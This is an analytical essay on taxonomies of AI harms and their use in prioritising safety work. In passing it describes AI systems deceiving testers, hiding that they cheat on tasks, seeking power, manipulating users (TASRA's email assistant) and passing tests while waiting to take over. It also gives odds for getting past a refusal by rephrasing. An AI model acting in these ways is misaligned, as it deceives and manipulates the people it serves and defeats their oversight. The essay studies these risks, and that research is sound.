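# Taxonomies of AI harms and their use in setting safety priorities

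## What counts as a harm, a hazard and a risk, and what a map of them is for

A taxonomy of AI harms is a set of categories and rules for sorting the damage that artificial intelligence systems do or might do. Researchers, companies and governments have published dozens. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a paper in *Patterns* by a group led from MIT, pooled 74 such documents and extracted 1,725 entries, ranging from plagiarism to pandemics.

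An official with money for two AI safety projects this year would have to choose among these entries. Spending an hour on each would take about 43 forty-hour weeks. Even after learning what people worry about, the official wouldn't know which two projects to fund, because many entries don't make clear what kind of thing they name (a flaw in a system, an accident, an injury), and the collection has no estimates of how likely or how bad any of it is.

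### One chatbot, six terms

The basic vocabulary comes from safety engineering. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), people writing about AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the words have different meanings in the fields they come from. A chatbot that sometimes gives the wrong dose when people ask about medicines can illustrate the differences.

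A hazard is a property, condition or state that can cause harm if something activates it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give high voltage and pathogens as examples in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review from Oxford. The chatbot's hazard is its tendency to state false doses fluently and confidently. This tendency exists even when nobody is using the chatbot.

An event is an occurrence, or a change in circumstances. For example, a father asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a toddler, it answers with an adult dose, and he measures it out. Under *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization, an event can also be something expected that doesn't happen, such as a chatbot not telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance.

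Harm is the damage itself, in this case the child's injured liver. The false sentence on the screen causes no harm if the father reads the label on the bottle and pours the medicine back.

Severity is how bad the harm would be, on a stated scale. The lexicon of risk terms from OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, cites European guidelines with four grades, based on factors such as whether an injury heals. The grades range from injuries that need only first aid to lasting damage to health and death.

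Likelihood is the chance of something happening. ISO's vocabulary standard, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces, lets people express it as a probability, a frequency or a judgment in words. *Safety aspects* (2014), an ISO/IEC guide for people who draft standards, has a breakdown that is more useful for safety work. In this breakdown, the probability of harm depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the damage.

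Some invented numbers show why the breakdown matters. Suppose people ask the chatbot a million dosing questions a month, one answer in a thousand contains a dangerous dose, and one in twenty people who get such an answer act on it without checking. That makes 50 people a month. If the same model answers a million questions a month in a hospital, where a pharmacist checks prescriptions and only one bad answer in 500 gets through, the figure falls to two, even though the model is just as unreliable and the hazard is therefore the same.

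Risk is the possibility of harm, measured by both its likelihood and its severity. Fifty mild stomach upsets and fifty liver failures a month are equally likely but very different risks. The standards define risk as a "combination" of likelihood and severity but don't require multiplying them, so two careful analysts can combine the same estimates in different ways.

A careless list could include the toddler's case three times, as "hallucination" (the hazard), "bad medical advice" (the event) and "physical injury" (the harm). *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for people who audit AI systems, cites catalogs that list "dataset bias" (a mechanism) alongside "discriminatory outcomes" (a harm) and "lack of team diversity" (a root cause). It avoids this by keeping the risk as the category and recording the mechanisms in a separate field. Without such a rule, the number of entries on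 a subject mostly reflects how finely someone divided it.

### Whose damage counts

Two definitions of risk are in use, and they lead to different lists of risks. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. The safety guide defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) quotes almost the same wording from the EU's AI Act. Under the first definition, a lawsuit and a new market both count as risks for the chatbot's maker. Harm to the toddler counts too, since ISO tells organisations to consider consequences for outsiders, but it is considered through the company's objectives and obligations, whereas an analysis under the safety definition starts with the child.

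Definitions of "harm" also vary in breadth. The safety guide's definition covers injury to people's health and damage to property or the environment. It excludes a bank's algorithm wrongly refusing a loan, and a flood of fake court documents that leaves people unable to trust real ones. Writers on AI usually want to include such cases, so they need a broader definition that covers damage to people, property, institutions, the environment or other things of value. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, complain that the literature rarely defines harm precisely. Their own definition, any adverse effect or damage to individuals, groups, systems or environments, isn't much more precise, because it doesn't specify what counts as adverse. They are right, though, that every harm taxonomy contains value judgments about what counts as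 harm and whose harm matters. Anyone who builds a taxonomy therefore makes some choices about priorities before estimating any probabilities.

### Lists, taxonomies, databases and maps

People call many kinds of documents "maps" of AI risk. These documents list different kinds of things, so readers can learn different things from them.

- A list is a set of names in any order. "Wrong medical advice" could be one line, with no rule for what belongs under it.
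- A taxonomy adds categories and rules for sorting. Researchers at DeepMind published a widely used one in 2022, with six main groups and 21 subcategories. Whoever sorts the dosing case has to decide whether it belongs with misinformation or somewhere else.
- A database of risks has a row for each thing that somebody thinks could go wrong, along with the document it came from. Slattery and colleagues built one. A row on medical advice needs no injured child behind it.
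- A database of incidents has a row for each thing that did go wrong, or that somebody reported as having gone wrong. The AI Incident Database, which volunteer editors maintain, held 869 incidents from 4,406 media reports in January 2025.
- A landscape map is a taxonomy with further information laid over it, such as how severe each kind of harm is, how much research it gets, or which laws deal with it.

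*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) is a landscape map of this last sort. The team used a language model to sort the risks that developers mention in the documentation of models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, into the same categories as the MIT entries and the recorded incidents. The themes that researchers emphasised most (governance, effects on society, threats to human agency) accounted for fewer than 15% of incidents. The largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, which both researchers and developers underplayed.

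The comparison is good evidence that researchers' expectations differ from press reports. It is much weaker evidence about which is closer to the true distribution of harm, so it doesn't show that researchers worry about the wrong things. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which may follow public attention more than probability or severity. Slow harms, such as a gradual loss of bargaining power among workers, also hardly ever produce a news story tied to a particular date.

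### Where a taxonomy sits in ISO 31000

ISO 31000 sets out a process for managing risk in any organisation. ISO offers it as guidance, not as a basis for certification. It confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023, and a committee is now drafting a third edition to replace it. Ziosi and colleagues follow the standard's structure, using five short names for the stages. For the company behind the chatbot, the stages would go roughly as follows.

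1. Planning. The company settles what it is examining, including the users who will ignore the warning not to seek medical advice, and sets criteria for how much risk it will accept. American aviation has a famously strict criterion of this kind: a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.
2. Identification. Staff find and describe what could go wrong (false doses, missed emergencies) and enter it in a register.
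3. Analysis. They estimate likelihood and severity, and arrive at something like the 50 people a month above, with a breakdown by seriousness of injury.
4. Evaluation. They compare the estimate with the criteria and decide whether they need to act.
5. Mitigation. They pick a measure, perhaps a block on dosing answers for children, and check whether they can accept the risk that remains.

ISO calls the first stage "scope, context and criteria" and the last "treatment". Treatment is broader than mitigation because it includes buying insurance and making an informed decision to accept the risk. Ziosi and colleagues leave out options that don't themselves reduce harm, such as insurance.

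Taxonomies and repositories belong to the second stage, where Ziosi and colleagues discuss them. Setting priorities requires the later stages. Analysis supplies the estimates, and evaluation compares them with the criteria to find where action is necessary. ISO says the treatment plan should set out the order of work, after the organisation has weighed the benefits of each option against its cost and effort. Cost can reverse a ranking. Suppose a million pounds would halve the chatbot's 50 injuries a month, while a hundred thousand would eliminate another system's ten equally serious injuries a month. The chatbot is the bigger risk, but each pound spent on the other system would prevent four times as many injuries.

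The stages overlap in practice. ISO describes the process as iterative, and Ziosi and colleagues note that many techniques for identifying risks extend into analysis and later stages. A taxonomy can itself affect priorities only by leaving harms out, since a harm that nobody identifies gets no priority, even though nobody decided that it should. But a taxonomy doesn't provide probabilities, so an official who uses one to rank harms is relying on estimates from elsewhere, perhaps without noticing.

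Slattery and colleagues are open about this, if not entirely consistent. They write that a full taxonomy can help companies and governments prioritise, and that the gaps in their database can guide research. They also acknowledge that they did not capture likelihood, severity or the interactions between risks, and that assessing likelihood and severity would help in prioritising. These omissions limit both uses. A thinly covered category could be a neglected danger or one that most authors considered and judged minor, and the official cannot tell which from the database.

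### Why the lists multiplied, and the trouble with "privacy"

Taxonomies of AI harms are recent. Rao and colleagues trace them to a 2016 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who sorted dangers by their cause. DeepMind's scheme followed in 2021 and 2022, and Shelby and colleagues published one with five categories of harm in 2023. In 2024, Abercrombie and colleagues published one for the general public because they believed people found the earlier schemes hard to use. Of the 74 documents in the *Patterns* paper, all but five appeared after 2020. Among the documents that specified a type of AI, large language models were the most common choice.

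Authors usually justify a new taxonomy by pointing to flaws in the old ones. Khan and Prithula find them too abstract, too coarse and too often tied to one domain, and offer more than 66 types of harm instead. A more practical reason is that a product team working through somebody else's categories before a launch may find a danger it would otherwise have missed. Slattery and colleagues recommend their own categories as a checklist for design reviews. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Koessler and Schuett that favours taxonomies for this reason, with the warning that they take a long time to build and can look complete when nobody has the data to show that they are. That warning seems right, especially for the longest lists. A team that has checked every category may still miss harms that the people who wrote the list did not think of.

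The other standard reasons for making a map are to give people a shared vocabulary and to let them compare frameworks. Slattery and colleagues describe the lack of a shared vocabulary with a term from psychology, the "jingle jangle" fallacies, in which people use one name for different things or different names for one thing. Their example of the first is "privacy", which refers in some documents to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data and in others to freedom from government surveillance.

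The two meanings of privacy, leakage and surveillance, have almost nothing in common when described using the six terms. With leakage, the hazard is personal data that the model has memorised, the event is a stranger extracting someone's address with the right prompt, and the harm might be stalking or identity theft. Developers can reduce leakage by cleaning the training data or filtering outputs. With surveillance, the hazard is a state's capacity to watch many people cheaply, the event is an official using it to pick out protesters, and the harm is an arrest, or a protest that people are too frightened to attend. A model that never leaked its training data would be just as useful to the official, and the remedies are largely legal. If a company reports that it has "addressed privacy" and means leakage, a reader who thinks it means surveillance will be badly misled. Similarly, two frameworks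 that each have a privacy category don't necessarily agree about anything.

More taxonomies don't automatically help with this. Each one uses its own names, and Slattery and colleagues concede that the number of competing schemes makes it harder to draw the research together. A single scheme can also give one risk two names. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* labelled a risk "pii-leakage" in version 2.0.0 ("PII" is personally identifiable information) and renamed it "sensitive-information-leakage" in version 3.0.0. Anyone who compared the two versions by label alone would conclude that one risk had been removed and another added.

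## Sorting harms by their cause

Labels don't reliably show whether two lists mean the same thing, so some classifications sort harms by how they come about. The cause of a harm also affects what can be done about it. A father who asks a chatbot for his toddler's dose of medicine would be harmed by a wrong answer he didn't want, whereas a criminal who wants help with a scam will rephrase his request if the chatbot refuses it. A safeguard that protects the father may therefore barely slow the criminal down.

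### Who, whether on purpose, and when

Slattery and colleagues' Causal Taxonomy classifies entries in their database using three questions. Each classified entry gets exactly one answer to each question.

- Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? The options are human, AI and other.
- Intent: is the risk an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional)? "Other" covers entries that don't make this clear.
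- Timing: does the risk occur before deployment or after it? "Other" means both, or that the source doesn't specify. Deployment means that end users have the product, so trouble inside a developer's own laboratory counts as pre-deployment.

"Intentional" is broader here than in ordinary speech. On a literal reading, a company that sells a product knowing it will put people out of work causes that harm intentionally, even if it would rather not.

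Suppose a document lists the risk that "a chatbot in public use gives parents wrong doses". The entity is AI, because the system produces the dose. The intent is unintentional, because the system was supposed to give correct answers, and the timing is post-deployment. Another document might list the risk that "developers train a medical chatbot on unreliable web pages", which is human, unintentional and pre-deployment. Both entries could describe the causes of the same child's injury, but they differ in entity and timing.

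By design, Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as the original authors presented it and tried not to add their own interpretation. The near-even split between human and AI causes in their database therefore reflects how people write about risk and is not a finding about what causes accidents.

### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

The three questions grew out of an older scheme. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015; formally published in 2016) classifies how an AI system becomes dangerous by combining two stages with four causes. Three causes are external to the system (on purpose, by mistake, environment) and one is internal (independently). Yampolskiy's examples include the following.

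| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An army builds a robot soldier, or a programmer sabotages the code | A hacker flips a sign, and a system for curing cancer starts trying to cause it |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that don't match human values | The system misunderstands a spoken command |
| Environment | Somebody runs a program found in a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips a bit in memory |
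| Independently | A self-improving system develops goals of its own | A system passes every test for years while waiting to take over |

Yampolskiy used this grid to argue that safety researchers worried too much about bad design and too little about bad people. He argued that an AI built to do harm is the most dangerous kind, because its maker can include every other type of flaw. The grid doesn't support that ranking. Design mistakes and messages from aliens take up the same amount of space in it, and it doesn't show which is more likely, though he says in the text that flipped bits are very rare.

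Slattery and colleagues started from this scheme because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited. Over three rounds, they used it to sort a sample of risks and changed whatever didn't fit. The most useful change was to separate the actor from the intention. Yampolskiy's grid mixes the two, since "on purpose" describes an intention and "independently" describes an actor, so a system that deceives its testers is in the same category as one that makes a mistake. The Causal Taxonomy can record both as caused by AI, with the deception marked intentional and the mistake unintentional.

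### A tree built on accountability

Another criticism of Yampolskiy is that he assumed a system's creators share a single intention. When many systems from different companies interact, there may be no such intention. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which uses a decision tree to classify harms to whole societies, therefore starts with whether anyone in particular is accountable.

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is type 1, "diffusion of responsibility".
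2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is type 4, "willful indifference". A company that accepts pollution or misinformation as a side effect of profit belongs here.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is type 5, "criminal weaponization". If they were, it is type 6, "state weaponization".

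The method comes from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. Each question divides all the remaining cases, so none is left out. Critch and Russell note that this alone doesn't make a taxonomy useful, since sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. They think a taxonomy is worth having only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions.

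By that standard, type 1 is the best part of the tree. Its real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People reversed the damage. Yampolskiy says that a group of AIs can be dangerous even if each of them is safe, but his grid classifies failures by how a particular system went wrong, and in the flash crash perhaps none did.

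Critch and Russell also tell a longer, fictional story about a "production web". Companies automate their management because their competitors do, and the automated companies find it quickest to trade with one another. Eventually they form a closed loop that can run without people, and it uses up farmland and drinking water that people need. The story describes how disaster could result from choices that look reasonable to each company at the time, though it isn't evidence that this will happen. A list limited to harms from malicious people and faulty machines would leave this kind out.

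The tree is weaker on ordinary misuse because its questions are about a technology's creators. If someone uses a company's chatbot to write scam emails, the creators didn't intend harm, so the case falls under one of types 2 to 4, although most people would call it crime. The discussion of type 5 includes a delivery-drone program that somebody repurposes to carry explosives. This example fits the tree only if the person who repurposes a system counts as one of its creators.

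### Four sources of catastrophe and three kinds of risk

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) covers only events with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, and identifies four sources of them.

- Malicious use, which they label an intentional cause. Somebody uses AI to make a pathogen or to spread propaganda.
- The AI race, an "environmental/structural" cause. Competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or to hand over control to them.
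- Organizational risks, an accidental cause. A laboratory leaks a model, or managers suppress their staff's worries. The comparison is with Chernobyl and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle.
- Rogue AIs, an internal cause. A system pursues a flawed objective to extremes, drifts towards new goals, seeks power or deceives the people in charge of it.

Causal schemes, like other taxonomies, can use the same name for different things. Yampolskiy used "environment" to mean cosmic rays and alien signals, but in this scheme it means competitive pressure.

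The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions include reliability challenges and loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy. "Systemic" here has the general sense of a risk to society from wide adoption, not the narrower meaning it has in EU law.

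The 2025 edition used the same three categories but listed somewhat different harms under them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) lists bias among that edition's malfunctions, and market concentration, environmental damage, privacy and copyright among its systemic risks. None of these has its own heading in the 2026 edition's risk chapter.

Malicious use and malfunction describe ways for something to go wrong, while the systemic category describes how widely people use the technology. Millions of people could lose their jobs to systems that work perfectly and that nobody is misusing, and a scheme with only the first two categories would omit that harm.

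None of these schemes has displaced the others. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) still reviews the MIT, TASRA and Hendrycks schemes side by side.

### From cause to remedy

The best argument for sorting harms by cause is that it helps in choosing a remedy. Intent matters a great deal to that choice, because people who intend harm adapt to safeguards.

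Suppose a chatbot refuses requests for poison recipes 999 times out of 1,000. A curious user who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal. But if a would-be poisoner asks 1,000 times in different words, and each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the developer then halves the failure rate, the risk of accidental exposure falls by half, but the poisoner can restore his odds by asking 2,000 times.

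It therefore makes sense to guard against misuse by limiting who can attempt it and how often. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest restricting access to the most dangerous models, along with better biosecurity and legal liability for developers. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens, and they fear that AI assistants could multiply that number many times. They also identify the main weakness of access limits, which is that if several research groups have a dangerous model and one of them publishes it, the others' caution achieves nothing.

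With malfunctions, nobody is looking for remaining errors to exploit, so better training and testing reduce the harm more directly. *TASRA* includes a story about an email assistant that suggests replies and explains them. It learns that people accept more suggestions when the explanation makes them nervous about offending someone, and over the years it makes a large part of the population distrustful. The company measured how much people used the product but never asked how it made them feel. A better measure would have revealed the problem. Critch and Russell also discuss a more fundamental fix called an assistance game, in which a system is uncertain what its user wants and learns from the user's behaviour. Such a system has a reason not to deceive the user, because deception would corrupt the information it learns from. They acknowledge that it can still malfunction if the designers set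 up the game wrongly.

Neither kind of remedy would have done much to prevent the flash crash. Every company could have tested its own algorithm thoroughly and still missed the interaction. Competition between developers poses a similar problem, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. The proposals for diffuse causes are therefore institutional. Critch and Russell want regulation of algorithms comparable to that of food and drugs, and at least one body that monitors how algorithms interact worldwide. Hendrycks and colleagues propose safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. These proposals match the causes, but they are far harder to bring about than a filter or a better test, and matching the causes is no evidence that they would work.

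To choose the right response to a harm, regulators need to know whether it is intentional as well as whether a human or an AI causes it. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions through training requirements, and risks from AI actions through technical standards. Training might help a nurse who trusts a chatbot too much, but it won't help with a terrorist, even though both risks are classified as human-caused. For the terrorist, a regulator might limit access instead.

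Sorting harms by timing mostly shows who can still act. Before deployment, the developer can fix a fault without exposing the public to it. After deployment, someone has to notice the harm and get a correction to users, which may be impossible if they have downloaded the model and run it offline.

Harms can also be sorted by what could have prevented them. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for India, adapts the MIT questions but first counts something as an "AI safety risk" if a new version of the AI could conceivably mitigate it. It therefore classifies malicious deepfakes as a design flaw, since better guardrails could have stopped the user. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably classify them as malicious use. I see no factual disagreement between the two classifications, because a user made the deepfake and a developer could have prevented it.

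The test leaves out job disruption and digital addiction, which no new version of a model can fix, even though Aggarwal and colleagues count such risks among the gravest from AI. It gives developers a useful list of things to work on, but a government that relied on it would overlook much of its own work.

### Harms with more than one cause

Sorting harms by cause assumes that each harm has a main cause. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, works in system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how people, equipment and rules together produce accidents. System safety treats safety as a property of the whole system, never of a model alone.

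Dobbe supports this with two examples. A facial recognition system that works flawlessly can still do serious harm if a malicious user relies on it to single out a group of people. Weather prediction models in aviation make mistakes, but flying with them is safe because crews get real-time measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. A reliable component is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for safety, and "malfunction" doesn't fully explain either case.

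He also objects to the word "unintended", which the 2025 edition of the international report applied to harm from malfunctions. A developer who knows that the model sometimes makes things up shouldn't be surprised by a false dose, even though the father is. Calling the harm unintended without saying by whom can shift responsibility onto the person least able to foresee it.

The difficulty is partly arithmetic. In the dosing case, eliminating the chatbot's bad answers would prevent all 50 injuries a month, and so would getting everyone to check. Each cause accounts for the whole harm, so there is no correct way to divide it between the AI and the humans.

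The label "AI" also doesn't show where to spend money. Halving the model's error rate would reduce the 50 to 25, while a prominent warning that cut the share of people who don't check from 5% to 1% would reduce it to 10.

Sorting harms by cause can also miss the role of competition. Suppose several companies release systems too early because each fears the others will release first, and an accident follows. The Causal Taxonomy would probably classify the cause as human and the outcome as unintentional. Both labels are correct, but they omit the pressure the companies put on one another, which a remedy would have to change.

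Slattery and colleagues concede much of this. They write that assigning risks to humans or AI is a simplification, since many risks emerge from the interaction of the two. They say their timing categories also simplify, since developers now deploy, monitor and retrain models in continuous cycles. They reply that the "other" level of the entity question, which covers about a fifth of the coded risks, contains the cases where the source was ambiguous or explicitly described an interaction. They add that the taxonomies they reviewed rarely included theories of such interactions.

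This is a fair defence of their record-keeping, because coders who stay faithful to a document can't supply an explanation that is missing from it. But it doesn't suffice for choosing remedies, because "other" mixes risks that do arise from interaction with risks for which the original authors specified no cause. The definitions also differ slightly. In the main table, the level covers interaction and unclear cases, while in the supplement it covers unclear cases and causes that are neither human nor AI. An official couldn't filter for "other" to find every risk that needs a joint remedy.

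A better scheme would separate "several causes" from "cause not stated" and allow each entry to have as many causes as it needs. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) already distinguished risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", which are conditions that contribute to several risks at once. With that distinction, coders could record competitive pressure once and link it to every accident it makes more likely. They would have more work, and the percentages would no longer add up to 100. But the entry for the dosing case could list the unreliable training data, the model's errors and the missing check, and the official could compare the cost of fixing each.

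## Sorting harms by what is damaged and who suffers

A full list of the causes of the toddler's overdose would help an official decide what to fix, but it would leave out how much damage the overdose did and who suffered it. The official would need to know those things too, so many classifications start from the damage.

### From six risk areas to seven domains

One of the most cited schemes comes from DeepMind. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorted the risks of language models into six areas. In *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (2022), Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues kept the six areas, renamed two and described 21 risks. They collected the risks in workshops where researchers tried to foresee problems, then searched the literature for any they had missed.

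They marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". Leaking private data was observed, because GPT-2 had output phone numbers and email addresses from its training text. Scams and help with writing malware were only anticipated. These labels go out of date quickly. By January 2025, malicious use was already among the most common types of incident Rao and colleagues sorted.

The DeepMind scheme covers only the operation of language models. It leaves out the working conditions of the people who label training data, and it refers readers elsewhere for the dangers of superintelligence.

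Slattery and colleagues based their Domain Taxonomy on the 2022 version and revised it over three rounds, as they did with Yampolskiy's grid. The risks that most often didn't fit were failures of AI systems, attacks on them, and failures of governance such as races between developers. The final taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The examples below are illustrations, and the last column follows the team's own coding of the DeepMind scheme.

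| Domain | A plain example | What it adds to the 2022 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination & toxicity | A voice assistant misunderstands people with one regional accent | Nothing |
| 2. Privacy & security | A chatbot reveals a stranger's home address | Attacks on AI systems themselves |
| 3. Misinformation | A chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose | Loss of a shared picture of reality |
| 4. Malicious actors & misuse | A fraudster imitates a daughter's voice to get money from her father | Nothing |
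| 5. Human-computer interaction | A lonely user comes to depend on a companion app | Loss of human agency |
| 6. Socioeconomic & environmental harm | Illustrators lose commissions to an image generator | Competitive races and failures of governance |
| 7. AI system safety, failures & limitations | A system finds a way to cheat on its task and hides it | The whole domain |

By that coding, the DeepMind scheme covers 13 of the 24 subdomains, and the other 11 are additions. Six of these make up the seventh domain: misalignment, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, opacity, the welfare of AI systems (which few frameworks mention) and interactions among several AI systems. The first two were a single subdomain until the third round, when the team separated what a system does from what it can do. The split seems sensible because a model that can design a weapon is dangerous in a criminal's hands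 even if it does exactly what it is told.

The additions make the scheme broader but less of a classification of damage. Slattery and colleagues present it as the half of their work that deals with consequences, but it also includes hazards, such as a model that nobody can interpret, and culprits, as in "Malicious actors & misuse". The source documents attribute 81% of the risks filed under fraud and manipulation to humans, and 87% of those filed under false or misleading information to AI, so choosing a domain often means choosing a cause as well.

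The Domain Taxonomy has no domain for bodily injury. The DeepMind scheme had a separate risk for false information that causes material harm, and gave wrong medical doses as one example. The Domain Taxonomy puts this risk under "False or misleading information" and mentions physical harm only in the description. An official who wanted to find every entry that could put a child in hospital would have to search several domains.

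### Four other ways to divide the damage

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, which appeared at a conference in 2023, asked what computing researchers mean when they write about harm. They define it as the "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's use in the world. From 172 articles and frameworks they drew five kinds:

- allocative harm, where a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, as when it refuses loans to one neighborhood;
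- representational harm, where it demeans or stereotypes a group;
- quality-of-service harm, where it works worse for some people than for others;
- interpersonal harm, such as stalking or harassment that the technology makes easier;
- social system harm, such as deeper economic inequality.

Every harm on this list happens to people or to their society. The definition leaves little room for harms that nobody has experienced yet. By the MIT coding, the scheme includes harms from 10 of the 24 subdomains, with nothing on weapons or in the seventh domain.

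The first two kinds are also prominent partly because of how the papers were found. Shelby and colleagues included "allocative harm" and "representational harm" in their search terms, which favored papers that use those phrases. They chose the terms because the two ideas had dominated the machine-learning literature since 2017.

The gap around future harms probably reflects a division between research communities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. Ethics papers concentrated on injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers focused mostly on anticipating dangers from capabilities that AI systems might develop. The ethics papers came from the same two conferences that published the 2022 DeepMind paper and the one by Shelby and colleagues.

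Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, built their taxonomy from eight government policies from the EU, the US and China, and 16 company policies from nine developers. They read the policies line by line without using language models, which might have invented entries. OpenAI's policy, for instance, banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a professional, while Google's banned unlicensed practice of those professions and of accounting. The team recorded the shared bans together and listed accounting as a separate risk. They identified 314 specific risks and grouped them into 45 categories, which they then grouped into 16 broader categories and finally into four.

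The toddler's case would probably fall under "advice in heavily regulated industries", a label that describes the rule the chatbot broke but leaves out the child. Usefully, every entry in the scheme is based on an official text. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a set of safety tests for language models, builds on the scheme. Fine detail helps there because a tester has to know exactly which requests a model should refuse. However, the scheme can't include a harm until somebody has written a rule about it.

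Some rules also treat the state as the victim, and preventing the supposed harm injures the people who are silenced. The 314 risks include "subverting state power" and "undermining national unity", both from Chinese policies. Zeng and colleagues say that forcing companies to avoid such risks amounts to censorship, and they warn that covering more categories isn't always better.

AIR 2024 has 314 entries, but they cover 11 of the 24 subdomains in the MIT coding, while DeepMind's list of 21 risks covers 13. The comparison favors DeepMind because the subdomains are derived from its categories, but it is still a reason to doubt that a longer list covers more kinds of harm.

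The harm framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm from intangible harm and asks who was harmed. Others have since adapted it into a severity scale. An injury or a financial loss is tangible, while a violation of privacy is intangible. Having to name a victim helps expose entries that describe a flaw that has not yet harmed anyone. The tangible label indicates how easily an observer could verify a harm, but a hurried reader may mistake it for a measure of severity. Years of secret surveillance may be harder to verify than a bruise, even though they are more serious.

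According to Rao and colleagues, the taxonomy that Abercrombie and colleagues wrote for the general public adds categories such as physical and psychological harm. The harm to the toddler's liver now clearly fits under physical harm, which suggests that writing for people outside the field can improve a taxonomy as well as simplify it.

### A biased hiring tool in three schemes

Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants, and it ranks women below equally qualified men.

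- In the Domain Taxonomy, this is "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", in the first domain. If the software instead made more errors on applications from people writing in their second language, "Unequal performance across groups" would fit better.
- In the scheme by Shelby and colleagues, it is mainly an allocative harm, because the women lose opportunities. It becomes a representational harm too if the software shows recruiters a summary that calls the women less committed.
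- In HARM66+, the list from Khan and Prithula, it is "Algorithmic Discrimination & Bias against Individual". This belongs to the category of financial or occupational harm, alongside job loss and scams.

All three descriptions of the event are reasonable, but they lead to different follow-up questions. The first raises the question of whether the model is fair, which can be tested. The second raises the question of who gets interviews. Counting them could reveal a problem even if the model passed its test, because recruiters may use the rankings unevenly. The HARM66+ label concerns a particular applicant and her income, so it raises the question of compensation. A regulator who used just one scheme could easily miss the other questions.

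### Repair, duration and redress

A taxonomy that sorts harms by victim can record several losses from one event. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski et al., 2023) pairs each victim with a type of harm. Its card for hate speech lists psychological harm to the reader, social harm to an outside group and legal harm to the publisher. A card for the hiring tool might list lost income for the applicants and, for the employer, a lawsuit and the loss of good candidates.

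Derczynski and colleagues call the schemes by DeepMind and by Shelby and colleagues invaluable for mapping harms but too broad for assessing a particular product. The same false sentence may be a high risk when a user asks about politics and a low risk when the user wants a short story, and identifying who would be harmed makes that difference clear.

Khan and Prithula classify victims into seven groups, from living individuals to abstractions such as public trust. They also argue that how seriously people take a harm should depend partly on whether it is reversible and how long it lasts.

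Reversibility matters for priorities because it affects whether a government can wait to act. A government might reasonably let a hiring tool run while it gathers evidence if the employer can compensate applicants later, but not a tool that might kill patients. Khan and Prithula rank their 11 categories from least to most reversible. Environmental harm comes first, since extinction is permanent, and financial or occupational harm comes last, since restitution, insurance or a new job can often make up for it.

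The ranking is rough. It treats damage to physical infrastructure as less reversible than physical or medical harm, even though engineers can rebuild a collapsed bridge and death is permanent. Khan and Prithula explain this by saying that a collapse may kill people, but those deaths belong in the medical category. Reversibility also varies far more within a category than the ranking allows for. A stomach upset and a destroyed liver are both medical harms, but only the stomach upset heals by itself. It would be better to record reversibility separately for each harm.

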